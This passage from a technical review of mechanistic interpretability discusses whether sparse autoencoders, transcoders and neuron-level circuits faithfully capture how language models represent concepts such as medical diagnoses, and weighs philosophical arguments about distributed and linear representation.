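Simple properties of tokens were much easier to find in single units. In layer 10, one unit detected line breaks with an AUC of 1.00 and another detected digits with an AUC of 0.97, about as well as the best combination of all the units in the block. For punctuation, the beginnings of words and capitalised words, the best unit scored 5 to 7 points lower than the combination. An operation that responds to boundaries between clauses and sentences, however, was spread over 21 units. By analogy, the word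 "kidney" might have its own unit while a diagnosis inferred from several symptoms might be spread over many, but Oskin didn't test medical concepts.

Strong activity was a poor guide to importance. In every layer, one direction accounted for 74–90% of the variation in these units' activations, but restoring that direction alone in layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. A search that starts with the most active units could therefore miss nearly everything that matters for performance.

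The number of units behind a concept also depended on training. Oskin trained another version with a penalty on units that tend to be active together. The average number of later units that take a given concept as input fell from 21 to 1.4, while the number of inputs needed to describe a unit's activity rose from about 2 to 15. The model still predicted text about as well as before. So the concept alone doesn't determine how many upstream units support it, since equally capable models can use very different circuits. All these results come from an unusual model design, with one training run per setting. Oskin thinks it plausible that ordinary transformers have a similar structure, but this hasn't been tested.

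### Duplicates that come from the dictionary

Feature splitting can also create apparent copies that exist only in the SAE or transcoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes cases where several features share one direction but respond in different contexts. In standard SAEs, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features belonged to redundant pairs.

If one upstream feature responds to kidneys in discharge notes and another to kidneys in recipes, only one is active in a typical text. Ablating that one removes the whole kidney signal, so the other does not serve as a backup.

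The choice of SAE also affects how necessary a feature appears. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated features that respond to one particular token, which lowered that token's score in all eight combinations of model and SAE tested. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the token still tended to keep roughly its place in the model's ranking, which the paper calls "locally redundant". With the other SAEs, it tended to lose its place. It is therefore safer to repeat an ablation with a second SAE before attributing redundancy to the model.

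### Omitting features that others predict

Correlated features clutter a circuit diagram, and cluster resampling makes it possible to leave some of them out. The usual methods set an omitted feature to zero or give it a value from another text. Cluster resampling instead copies the omitted features' values from tokens in the training data where the retained features have similar values. If "kidney" and "patient" are active in a note, "organ" is probably active in similar notes too, so the method can restore "organ" without listing it in the circuit.

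Cluster resampling was tested on a model with only 216,000 parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Features were removed as long as the model's predictions stayed close to the original. In one example, cluster resampling produced a circuit of 20 features, while setting omitted features to zero produced one of 59. The two circuits' predictions were about equally close to the original, with average divergences of 0.20 and 0.18 per layer, respectively.

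Some of the 39 additional features may well carry no information of their own. Setting a feature to zero while the features that usually accompany it stay active can create a combination that the model has never processed. A search may keep the feature only because removing it has this effect.

But a predictable feature can still be a necessary cause. Suppose that in the original example, U2 is active at 1 and U3 at 3 whenever U1 is active at 2. Cluster resampling could keep only U1, recover the other two values from it, and restore the cluster's full activation of 2.1. The diagram would then show U1, which produces an activation of only 0.8 by itself, and omit U2 and U3, which produce the other 1.3.

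The small model also had two features that together identified words whose second letter is "l", which neither could do alone. One responded to words containing an "l", and the other to words that either start with "p" or have "l" as their second letter. If the second feature is usually active in texts where the first is, a shorter circuit could omit one of them.

Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose of the circuit. A shorter list may be enough to recognise what information the model has about a text, but changing the concept or explaining why it became active also requires knowing the predictable causes. Ablating the omitted features together in the original model would show whether they have an effect of their own. If nothing changes, they could still be backups for the remaining features, and ablating both groups together would test this.

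## Whether the traced circuit is the model's own

Researchers calculate the contributions in an attribution graph from transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Even a transcoder that matches an MLP's outputs exactly may compute them differently, and the graph can then give the wrong causes for a concept.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, discusses how a traced circuit can differ from the model's own. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so badly chosen features make the description awkward but don't misstate how the model computed the activation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself. It can have easily interpretable features and a small error on its training texts but still respond differently from the model when a text changes.

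### A shortcut for a familiar case

Olah's example is a layer that turns each number in its input into its absolute value. For each number x, two neurons are enough:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs zero. If x is −0.7, the first outputs zero and the second outputs 0.7. When Olah trained transcoders on random inputs to this layer, the transcoders recovered these neurons almost exactly.

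He then made one fixed input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that is active on p and writes all of p at once:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

where λ and b are constants. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer has nothing like it, since it treats every number separately. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also shifted, so that they were no longer active on p.

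The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut, because reproducing p in the layer's own way takes three active features and using the datapoint feature takes only one. Olah varied the strength of the penalty and how often p occurred, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

The same could happen if the training texts often repeat one textbook case. Suppose an MLP passes on "fever", "weight loss" and "thrush" independently, and all three have strength 1 in that case. A transcoder could learn a "textbook patient" feature, ReLU(fever + weight loss + thrush − 2), that writes all three findings. For this patient, the MLP and the feature both output (1, 1, 1). If the fever drops to 0.5, the MLP outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), weakening weight loss and thrush along with the fever.

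The transcoder makes no error on the textbook patient, so error nodes would not reveal this fault. Interventions can reveal it, because weakening "fever" in the original model would leave "thrush" unchanged, contrary to what the transcoder predicts. This is why Ameisen and colleagues treat the replacement model as a proxy and test its graphs on the original.

A transcoder for a single layer can also differ only so much from the layer's own computation, because it has only one non-linear step in which to match the layer's output, and the next transcoder has to match the next layer's output. Olah points out that two sorting programs that must hold the same list in memory after every step are probably the same program.

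### Comparing how the outputs change

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input increases slightly. For the textbook patient, the two Jacobians are very different.

| Input that increases slightly | Rate of change of the MLP's outputs (fever, weight loss, thrush) | Rate of change of the datapoint feature's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
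| Weight loss | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Thrush | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for such differences to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. Six of the nine entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Real layers have Jacobians with millions of entries, so the full calculation would take a great deal of compute. Olah therefore multiplies both tables by a random vector v and compares only the results. If v picks out fever, the results are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and their squared difference is 2. Weight loss and thrush also give 2, so the average is 2. Multiplying it by the number of inputs, 3, gives the full penalty of 6.

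In the absolute-value example, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted. However, a transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using a feature with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a feature is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it can change the Jacobian considerably.

Superposition complicates the comparison further. If "kidney" is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for "kidney" and nine small ones for everything else. A good transcoder should reproduce the large component but not necessarily the small ones, so the match doesn't need to be perfect. He presents all of this as preliminary and has low confidence in it.

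### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to stray, because a feature in an early layer can write the output of a later layer directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer combines them:

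answer = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

where e, f, g and h are the outputs of the first four neurons. If both pairs differ, two of these outputs are 1 and the answer is 1. If only one pair differs, the answer is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is positive and wrote that answer directly. In the original network, however, the second layer depends on the first, and cutting the connection between them breaks the network.

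The sparsity penalty again favours the shortcut. In many cross-layer transcoders, it depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the vectors that a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, say the penalty is 1. If the feature also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the penalty rises to √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate, equally active feature for the second layer would instead raise the total penalty to 2.

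The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. When Lange and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next token came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions came about equally from all depths. Nobody knows the true circuits for these prompts, so the comparison cannot establish which graphs were right.

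One reader of the post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Skipping a step in a medical graph matters in practice because a researcher cannot suppress an intermediate diagnosis that the graph leaves out.

This bias removes intermediate steps rather than adding false ones, so it can't easily explain the preeclampsia graph, which was built with a cross-layer transcoder and still includes a diagnosis between the symptoms and the answer. The bias is a better reason to doubt a direct edge from a symptom to a disease.

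### Transcoder features that copy neurons

One can also check a transcoder by looking for its features in the MLP itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with the neuron features described earlier, each of which closely matches one neuron in both its read and write directions.

Finding a neuron's read direction is complicated in current models because each neuron multiplies two readings, g and u, after passing g through a non-linear function. When g is large, the function hardly changes it, so the neuron's activation is roughly g × u. At g = 3 and u = 3, raising either reading by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.3, so the neuron responds most to the sum of its two read directions. At g = 3 and u = −3, raising u by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the activation, but raising g by 0.1 subtracts 0.3, so the neuron responds most to the difference between the two directions. The researchers therefore count each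 neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

The matches also hold for activations, since a neuron's activation alone predicted when its matching feature would be active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, though, the features were active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they seem to be active in only some of the contexts where their neurons are.

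The high shares of neuron features reported earlier for Gemma 3 also appear in other model families. Two thirds of the way through the Qwen, Llama and Gemma 2 models, neuron features accounted for between 38.0% and 64.9% of all feature activations. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, except in one case where they made up about 38%.

The remaining features are less secure. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. The layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice, so making the transcoder 30 times as wide did not uncover many more stable features.

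The Jacobians support the same conclusion. The researchers treated each Jacobian as one long vector and calculated its cosine similarity to the MLP's Jacobian. The results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were as follows.

| Part of the transcoder | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active features | About 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | About 0.3 |
| All other features | About 0.05 |

They repeated the test on six transcoders, two for each of the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the late layers of all six, neuron features alone matched the MLP as well as the whole transcoder did. The other features scored around 0.1, except in the last few layers. Keeping only the most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

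This test somewhat favours neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose ten equally active neurons together represent "kidney", and their read and write directions are all at right angles to each other. Ten neuron features would reproduce their Jacobian exactly and score 1. One "kidney" feature that reads and writes along the average of the ten directions would score only 1/√10, or 0.32, even if later layers use only that average. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. The failure to recur in a second training run is stronger evidence.

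Transcoder features detect some phrases that individual neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons and transcoder features that detect 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "public health", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. A trace through neurons might therefore have no single node for a term such as "kidney failure". But the researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as units or the transcoder has merely learned that they are common.

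In another example, Gemma 3 4B had no neuron specific to the colour red. Three polysemantic neurons were active when it translated the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features, each combining two to four neurons, responded only to the colour.

Traced concepts can differ greatly in how widely they are spread over neurons. If a concept's features are neuron features, each amounts to a single neuron, though the concept as a whole may involve several. A feature like the one for "red" is spread over a handful of neurons. A feature that matches no neuron might be spread over hundreds, or it might have no counterpart in the model, and the number of neurons listed for it doesn't show which is true.

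### Circuits of plain neurons

If so many features are neurons, perhaps tracing a circuit doesn't require a transcoder. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for subject–verb agreement without one. Their circuit of about 200 neurons was as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE features. They made two changes to the usual method.

They first recorded the neurons' activations before the MLP's last set of weights mixes them. The mixing makes even a simple cause look widely spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron can write to all 4,096 coordinates of an MLP's output, so an experimenter who treats the coordinates as the units of analysis could find thousands of small contributors where there is only one neuron.

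They also changed how they scored each neuron's influence. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in an altered text ("The parent") to its value in the original ("The parents"). At each step it measures how much a small change in that activation would shift the model's preference for "are" over "is", and then it averages the results. Arora and colleagues used ten steps. The method is slow and tends to be noisy in deep models.

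They replaced it with RelP, which fixes the non-linear steps at their values for the given text and needs only one calculation. One such step multiplies a number x by a factor that depends on x. For x = 2 the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. If one upstream neuron supplied 1.5 of the 2, RelP credits it with 1.5 × 0.88 = 1.32 and the others with the remaining 0.44. When a neuron multiplies two values, such as 3 and 4, an ordinary calculation would credit each with 12. RelP halves both credits to 6, so they add up to the actual output.

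RelP also works on a simplified version of the model, but Arora and colleagues used it only to choose the neurons. They then tested the circuit by ablation in the original Llama, using 40 new sentence pairs for each of four sentence types. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a second network learned the right mechanism.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a circuit of 200 contains about 0.04% of them. Two hundred neurons are far too many to call the behaviour local, but far fewer than the thousands that an SAE feature can involve. The count covers the whole path from the noun to the verb, across several layers and tokens, so the number of neurons that represent "plural" at any one point may be much smaller.

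Circuits traced with transcoders and circuits traced through neurons often agree. For the question about the capital of a city's state, Arora and colleagues' neuron circuit in Llama resembles the one that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of graph for the same model and also found a striking overlap between the chosen units. Neuron graphs do not use a trained dictionary, which could introduce units that the model lacks, so the agreement is good evidence that the features are the model's own. It is weaker evidence for the edges, because both methods hold attention and rescaling fixed and would share any resulting error.

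### A language model with known features

The true features of an ordinary language model are unknown, so nobody can compare a transcoder's features with them. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can write to the residual stream at any token, which forces the neurons to specialise. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could correctly identify which texts activate it 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

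The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features with eight active, the same as the layer itself. For every neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar write direction, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the true write directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |

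The transcoder also did better in other configurations. With only four active features, for example, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378. Korznikov and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an SAE can divide the output into any convenient set of directions, but a transcoder must also learn to predict from the input when each direction is needed.

This strongly supports choosing transcoders over SAEs, but the recovery is far from complete. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. By a rough calculation, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24 by chance. The transcoder's error was only 1%, so an attribution graph would have contained very small error nodes even though many of its features pointed in noticeably wrong directions. Rarely active neurons may explain part of this gap, since they count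 fully in the average similarity but hardly affect the error.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense "student" MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has eight times as many. They then measured how strongly each student neuron was active when a given sparse neuron was. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each student neuron's activity.

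One student neuron mixed four unrelated functions, each of which had its own neuron in the sparse layer:

- names of body parts after "own"
- verbs after "they"
- "again" or "in" after "together"
- expressions of time after "upon"

For anatomy, this is the clearest available example of a function spread over neurons that it shares with other functions. Anyone tracing the student's neurons would find a node that is as much for verbs as for body parts, whereas the sparse layer separates the two. The function is not spread over the whole layer, however, since twenty neurons are only 2% of the student.

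The figure of 20 is approximate because seven other sparse neurons are active at the same time, and some of the measured activity may come from them. The student also learned only to imitate another layer, not to predict text. It shows how compression can affect a body-part feature, but the many neuron features in Gemma's late layers suggest that larger models do not always compress their features this way. The sparse model is too small to provide much evidence about medicine, as its neurons mostly capture simple patterns in children's stories.

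### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2 small, an ordinary model with a partly known circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already examined this circuit with per-layer transcoders.

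Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and selected the most influential ones from the graph for 1711. It then measured each selected feature's direct effect on every two-digit answer, for about 100 starting years.

| Feature | Effect on the answer | Dependence on the starting year |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Raises numbers above 12, especially above 60 | Very little: raises 62 even after 1790 |
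| 461858 | Raises numbers from about 10 to 30 and lowers larger ones | Active only for years ending in 06 to 14 |
| 349410 | Raises numbers around 11 | Active only for 1711 |
| 402486 | Raises small numbers and lowers larger ones | Active only for years ending in less than 27 |
| 399423 | Raises even numbers and lowers odd ones | Active for odd years |

The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments needed for the original result. Feature 425104, for instance, is active before later years in ordinary text, including one in Roman numerals. But the features do not divide the task as GPT-2's neurons do. Some favour large numbers regardless of the starting year, others resemble entries in a lookup table, and one makes the right answer less likely.

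Many narrow features could still produce correct answers together, with one set for starting years near 11 and others for later years. That mechanism would differ from a general comparison and resemble the lookup table that Lange and colleagues found in their network. But the measurements may exaggerate the difference. In ordinary text, feature 349410 was also active for numbers other than 11, and Goodfire suggests that measuring each feature in isolation does not capture how the features interact. Choosing features from several prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

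Goodfire describes no interventions on GPT-2 itself, so the experiment leaves open how much of the mismatch is a fault of the transcoder.

### Checks for a concept circuit

Quite different circuits can pass the same test, so a claimed circuit for a concept such as "kidney failure" should pass several:

1. Error nodes should supply little of the concept's input, calculated with the concept as the target of the graph. A large share means that the circuit is incomplete. A small share is necessary but, as the textbook patient shows, not sufficient.

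2. The circuit should predict what happens when one clue changes slightly. If a note mentions a milder fever, only the features that depend on fever should weaken. Comparing Jacobians tests this for a single layer.

3. Suppressing the upstream features in the original model should weaken the concept several steps later. The researcher should leave attention free to change, suppress the features both singly and together, and compare the result with suppressing equally active but unrelated features. It is best to measure the concept with a direction that does not come from the transcoder, so that an error in its encoder cannot affect both the prediction and the test.

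4. Direct edges should survive a search for missing steps. If a cross-layer transcoder shows an edge from "thrush" straight to "HIV", per-layer transcoders may reveal "immune deficiency" in between. Suppressing that feature in the original model would then show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

5. The important features should recur in a transcoder trained from a different random start, or correspond to neurons. A graph built from neurons provides a further comparison.

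6. The circuit should hold for other notes about the same condition, including notes that describe it in different words.

7. A claim that the concept is spread over many neurons needs a count of neurons, taken before the MLP mixes their outputs. The researcher should restore the most influential neurons one after another, with the rest ablated, and report how many it takes to bring the concept back.

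## Whether distributed causes imply a distributed representation

Attribution graphs show many causes behind a concept, and it is tempting to conclude that the model represents the concept in a distributed way. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Many upstream features contribute to a concept cluster.
2. Removing those features changes the cluster.
3. What a concept is for the model depends on what produces it and what uses it.
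4. Therefore, the model's representation of the concept is distributed.

The conclusion does not follow, even if all three premises are true. The premises also differ in how much evidence supports them.

### Whether sparse training creates the many features

The features in an attribution graph come from a network trained to keep few units active. Whether a concept is split into five features or fifty may therefore depend on that training and not on the language model.

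Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that when an SAE rebuilds an activation from a few features, this does not show that the features are parts of the activation's meaning. He compares the features to pieces of printed words. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and recombining them would reproduce many words, but no column would be part of any word's meaning. Grindrod accepts that the features, unlike the columns, often have an interpretation, which is some evidence that they are parts of the activation's meaning.

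That evidence may be weaker than it looks. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and co-authors on SAEs with frozen, random encoders and decoders. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and at classifying texts from a few features.

The best reply is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). If the division were arbitrary, it should change with the size of the SAE and the texts used to train it. The paper reports on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs. When SAEs were trained on five different collections of text, any two shared 26–59% of their features. Principal component analysis finds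 the directions of greatest variation without encouraging sparsity. When it was used instead, most pairs shared none of their components, and no pair shared more than 15%.

Their explanation is that each activation is a sum of "atomic" features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are fixed directions, and only a few of the strengths z are above zero for any text x. If "kidney" and "failure" often occur together, an SAE could learn one feature for the pair and activate it instead of two. But it would then need a "no failure" feature to describe a healthy kidney and a "no kidney" feature to describe heart failure, making three features where "kidney" and "failure" would have been enough. Peng and colleagues prove more generally that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use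 at least twice as many active features.

The proof assumes that atoms exist, so it can't show that they do, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The matches are evidence that atoms exist, but all the SAEs were trained to favor sparsity, so they could share any distortion this causes. The results may not carry over to transcoders, since few features of Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoder recurred after retraining.

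Peng and colleagues also predict that a broad feature lost in a larger SAE should return in a still larger one. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered each level best, and some broad features did disappear and return. If anatomy features follow the same pattern, a large enough SAE could have both an "organ" feature and a "kidney" feature. However, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption got worse as SAEs grew.

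Researchers still find many causes when they don't use a learned dictionary. The circuit for subject–verb agreement, for example, has 200 neurons. It is therefore plausible that the causes are distributed, but the number of contributing features depends partly on the tool used to find them.

### What removing a cause establishes

The second premise is largely untested for medical concepts, because the preeclampsia experiment examined only the path from the diagnosis to the answer. A statement of the premise must also specify whether the experimenter removes the causes one at a time or together, since causes can be redundant.

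A successful test would show that the upstream features cause the concept cluster, but not that they are part of its representation. Deleting the word "kidney" from the text would also change the cluster, but the word is not part of the representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a more specific condition. An activation represents a property only if the model uses the activation's information about that property, so that removing that information makes the model worse at its task.

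Under this condition, it matters which information the model uses. A pregnancy feature supplies information about pregnancy, which the preeclampsia features combine with information about blood pressure. Ablating the pregnancy feature could remove the preeclampsia diagnosis even though the feature represents only pregnancy.

### Whether causes and uses determine a concept

The third premise has support in philosophy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that a representation's function depends on the parts of the system that use it as well as on its causes. A simpler theory, that an activation represents whatever causes it, has two problems. The paper points out that a dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help cause the same brain activity, so the theory doesn't settle which of them the activity represents. The theory also has trouble explaining errors.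 If a kidney feature becomes active for a kidney-shaped swimming pool, the theory implies that the feature represents "kidneys or pools" and that its activation is not a mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much a system's use of an activation should count in deciding whether that activation is a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: an activation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for a task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The paper drops the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation does not by itself explain failure. It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. On Harding's criteria, a model could represent kidneys for diagnosis but not for completing a recipe.

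If a concept depends partly on how it is used, it matters whether a feature has the same effect in every text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested this in Gemma 2 2B using three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, applied to activations after layer 12. The researchers ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction of an activation, then again with one active feature removed, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They repeated this for up to 64 texts per feature.

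They then scaled each change to length 1 and compared the directions. Suppose removing a feature changes the scores along (1, 0) in two texts and along (0, 1) in a third. The three pairs of texts have cosine similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.33. If removing the feature changed the scores in the same direction in every text, the average would be 1.

The study compared features tied to a fact (the country a city is in) with features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

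| Features and SAE type | Number analysed | One consistent direction | Effects confined to a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) |
| Fact, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) |
| Fact, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) |
| Operation, all three types | 239 | 3 | 3 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 fact features had one consistent effect. A feature always writes along the same direction, so the variation must come from what later layers do with it. Varied effects make sense for the operation features, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to make different words more likely. But 56% of the fact features and two thirds of the operation features fitted none of the study's categories, so their pattern is unknown. The results also come from one layer of one model.

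These findings make it hard to define a concept by its effect in a single text. If a "kidney" feature makes "dialysis" more likely in a discharge note and "pie" more likely in a recipe, then under that definition it would have to represent two different concepts. A defender of the third premise can say instead that the whole pattern of uses across texts determines the concept.

### Many causes of a single feature

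All three premises could be true of the "heart attack" neuron described earlier, which adds up evidence from four symptoms, and the representation would still consist of one neuron. In real models too, a single feature can often identify a disease chapter nearly as well as the whole activation vector can.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) uses a row of falling tiles to distinguish causing from representing. The first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. The second tile's fall reliably indicates that the first has fallen, but saying that it "represents" the first fall to the third tile adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, an arrow in an attribution graph shows that one feature influences another, but not that either is part of the other's representation.

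The best reply uses the third premise, that causes and uses make a concept what it is. If so, the symptoms are part of the concept "heart attack" and not merely events that precede it. But this only supports the conclusion that a concept's meaning depends on relations throughout the model, and a single neuron could still carry the concept. Similarly, the value of a banknote depends on a central bank and on everyone who accepts the note, yet the note itself can be in one wallet.

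An experiment could separate the two possibilities by setting the heart-attack neuron to its usual activation in a text that mentions none of the symptoms. If the model then behaves as it does for a patient with a heart attack, the neuron is sufficient to carry the concept. If it does so only when the symptom features are also active, later layers may be reading the diagnosis from several features together. This can happen in a transformer because the symptom features remain in the residual stream alongside the diagnosis.

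### Concepts as single directions

Researchers who hold that concepts are single directions treat the number of causes as irrelevant to the form of the representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. In a causal version, the differences within pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

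The evidence depends on how researchers define the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A study of LLaMA 2 7B found directions for gender and for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole, which is especially relevant to anatomy.

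Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly calls the hypothesis a family of claims, which differ in which representations count as the same. Evidence that "kidney" has a direction in one layer therefore doesn't establish the strong version of the hypothesis, and a counterexample elsewhere doesn't refute the weak version.

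### Concepts that need several dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue that some features need several dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes divides it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they can vary independently. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, is reducible because only one breed is active at a time.

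Days of the week are their main example. Counting Monday as day 0, day k has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Spacing the seven days evenly around a unit circle places Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A slanted axis could give all seven days different values, but moving two days forward would then change the value by a different amount for each starting day, whereas on the circle it is always a rotation of 103 degrees.

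"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, found by grouping SAE features with similar directions. It then tests whether models use such circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 day prompts and 10 month prompts correctly despite having the circles, so a concept's geometry can be found in a model that can't use it for the task.

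In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation at the word for the day to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. When they moved the position to points inside the circle, Mistral's answers suggested that it encodes the day in the angle.

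Single directions, one for each day, would not explain why Mistral places "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. However, Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. They also agree that the circle is linear in the broader sense that it lies in a plane.

Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE would tend to cover the circle with many similar features, because the sparsity penalty is higher when two axes are used together. Several "day" features that look like separate causes in an attribution graph might therefore be parts of one two-dimensional feature. A concept that needs two dimensions still isn't necessarily distributed over many units, for the same reason that rank alone could not identify a distributed code.

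### Meaning as relations to other features

Holism about meaning is the view that relations among expressions help determine what they mean. Grindrod and co-authors had earlier argued that language models embody this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. A word's neighbours matter rather than its exact position, so two models with different numbers of dimensions can capture the same meanings.

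SAE features seem to suggest a rival picture, in which the meaning of "king" combines features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod used an SAE for a small model to examine the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. Four features were noticeably active: one for forms of "grow", one for "-ing" endings, one for words that predict "me" or "I", and one for verbs about the body. The "grow" feature already supplies most of the word's meaning, so the four do not look like basic parts of that meaning.

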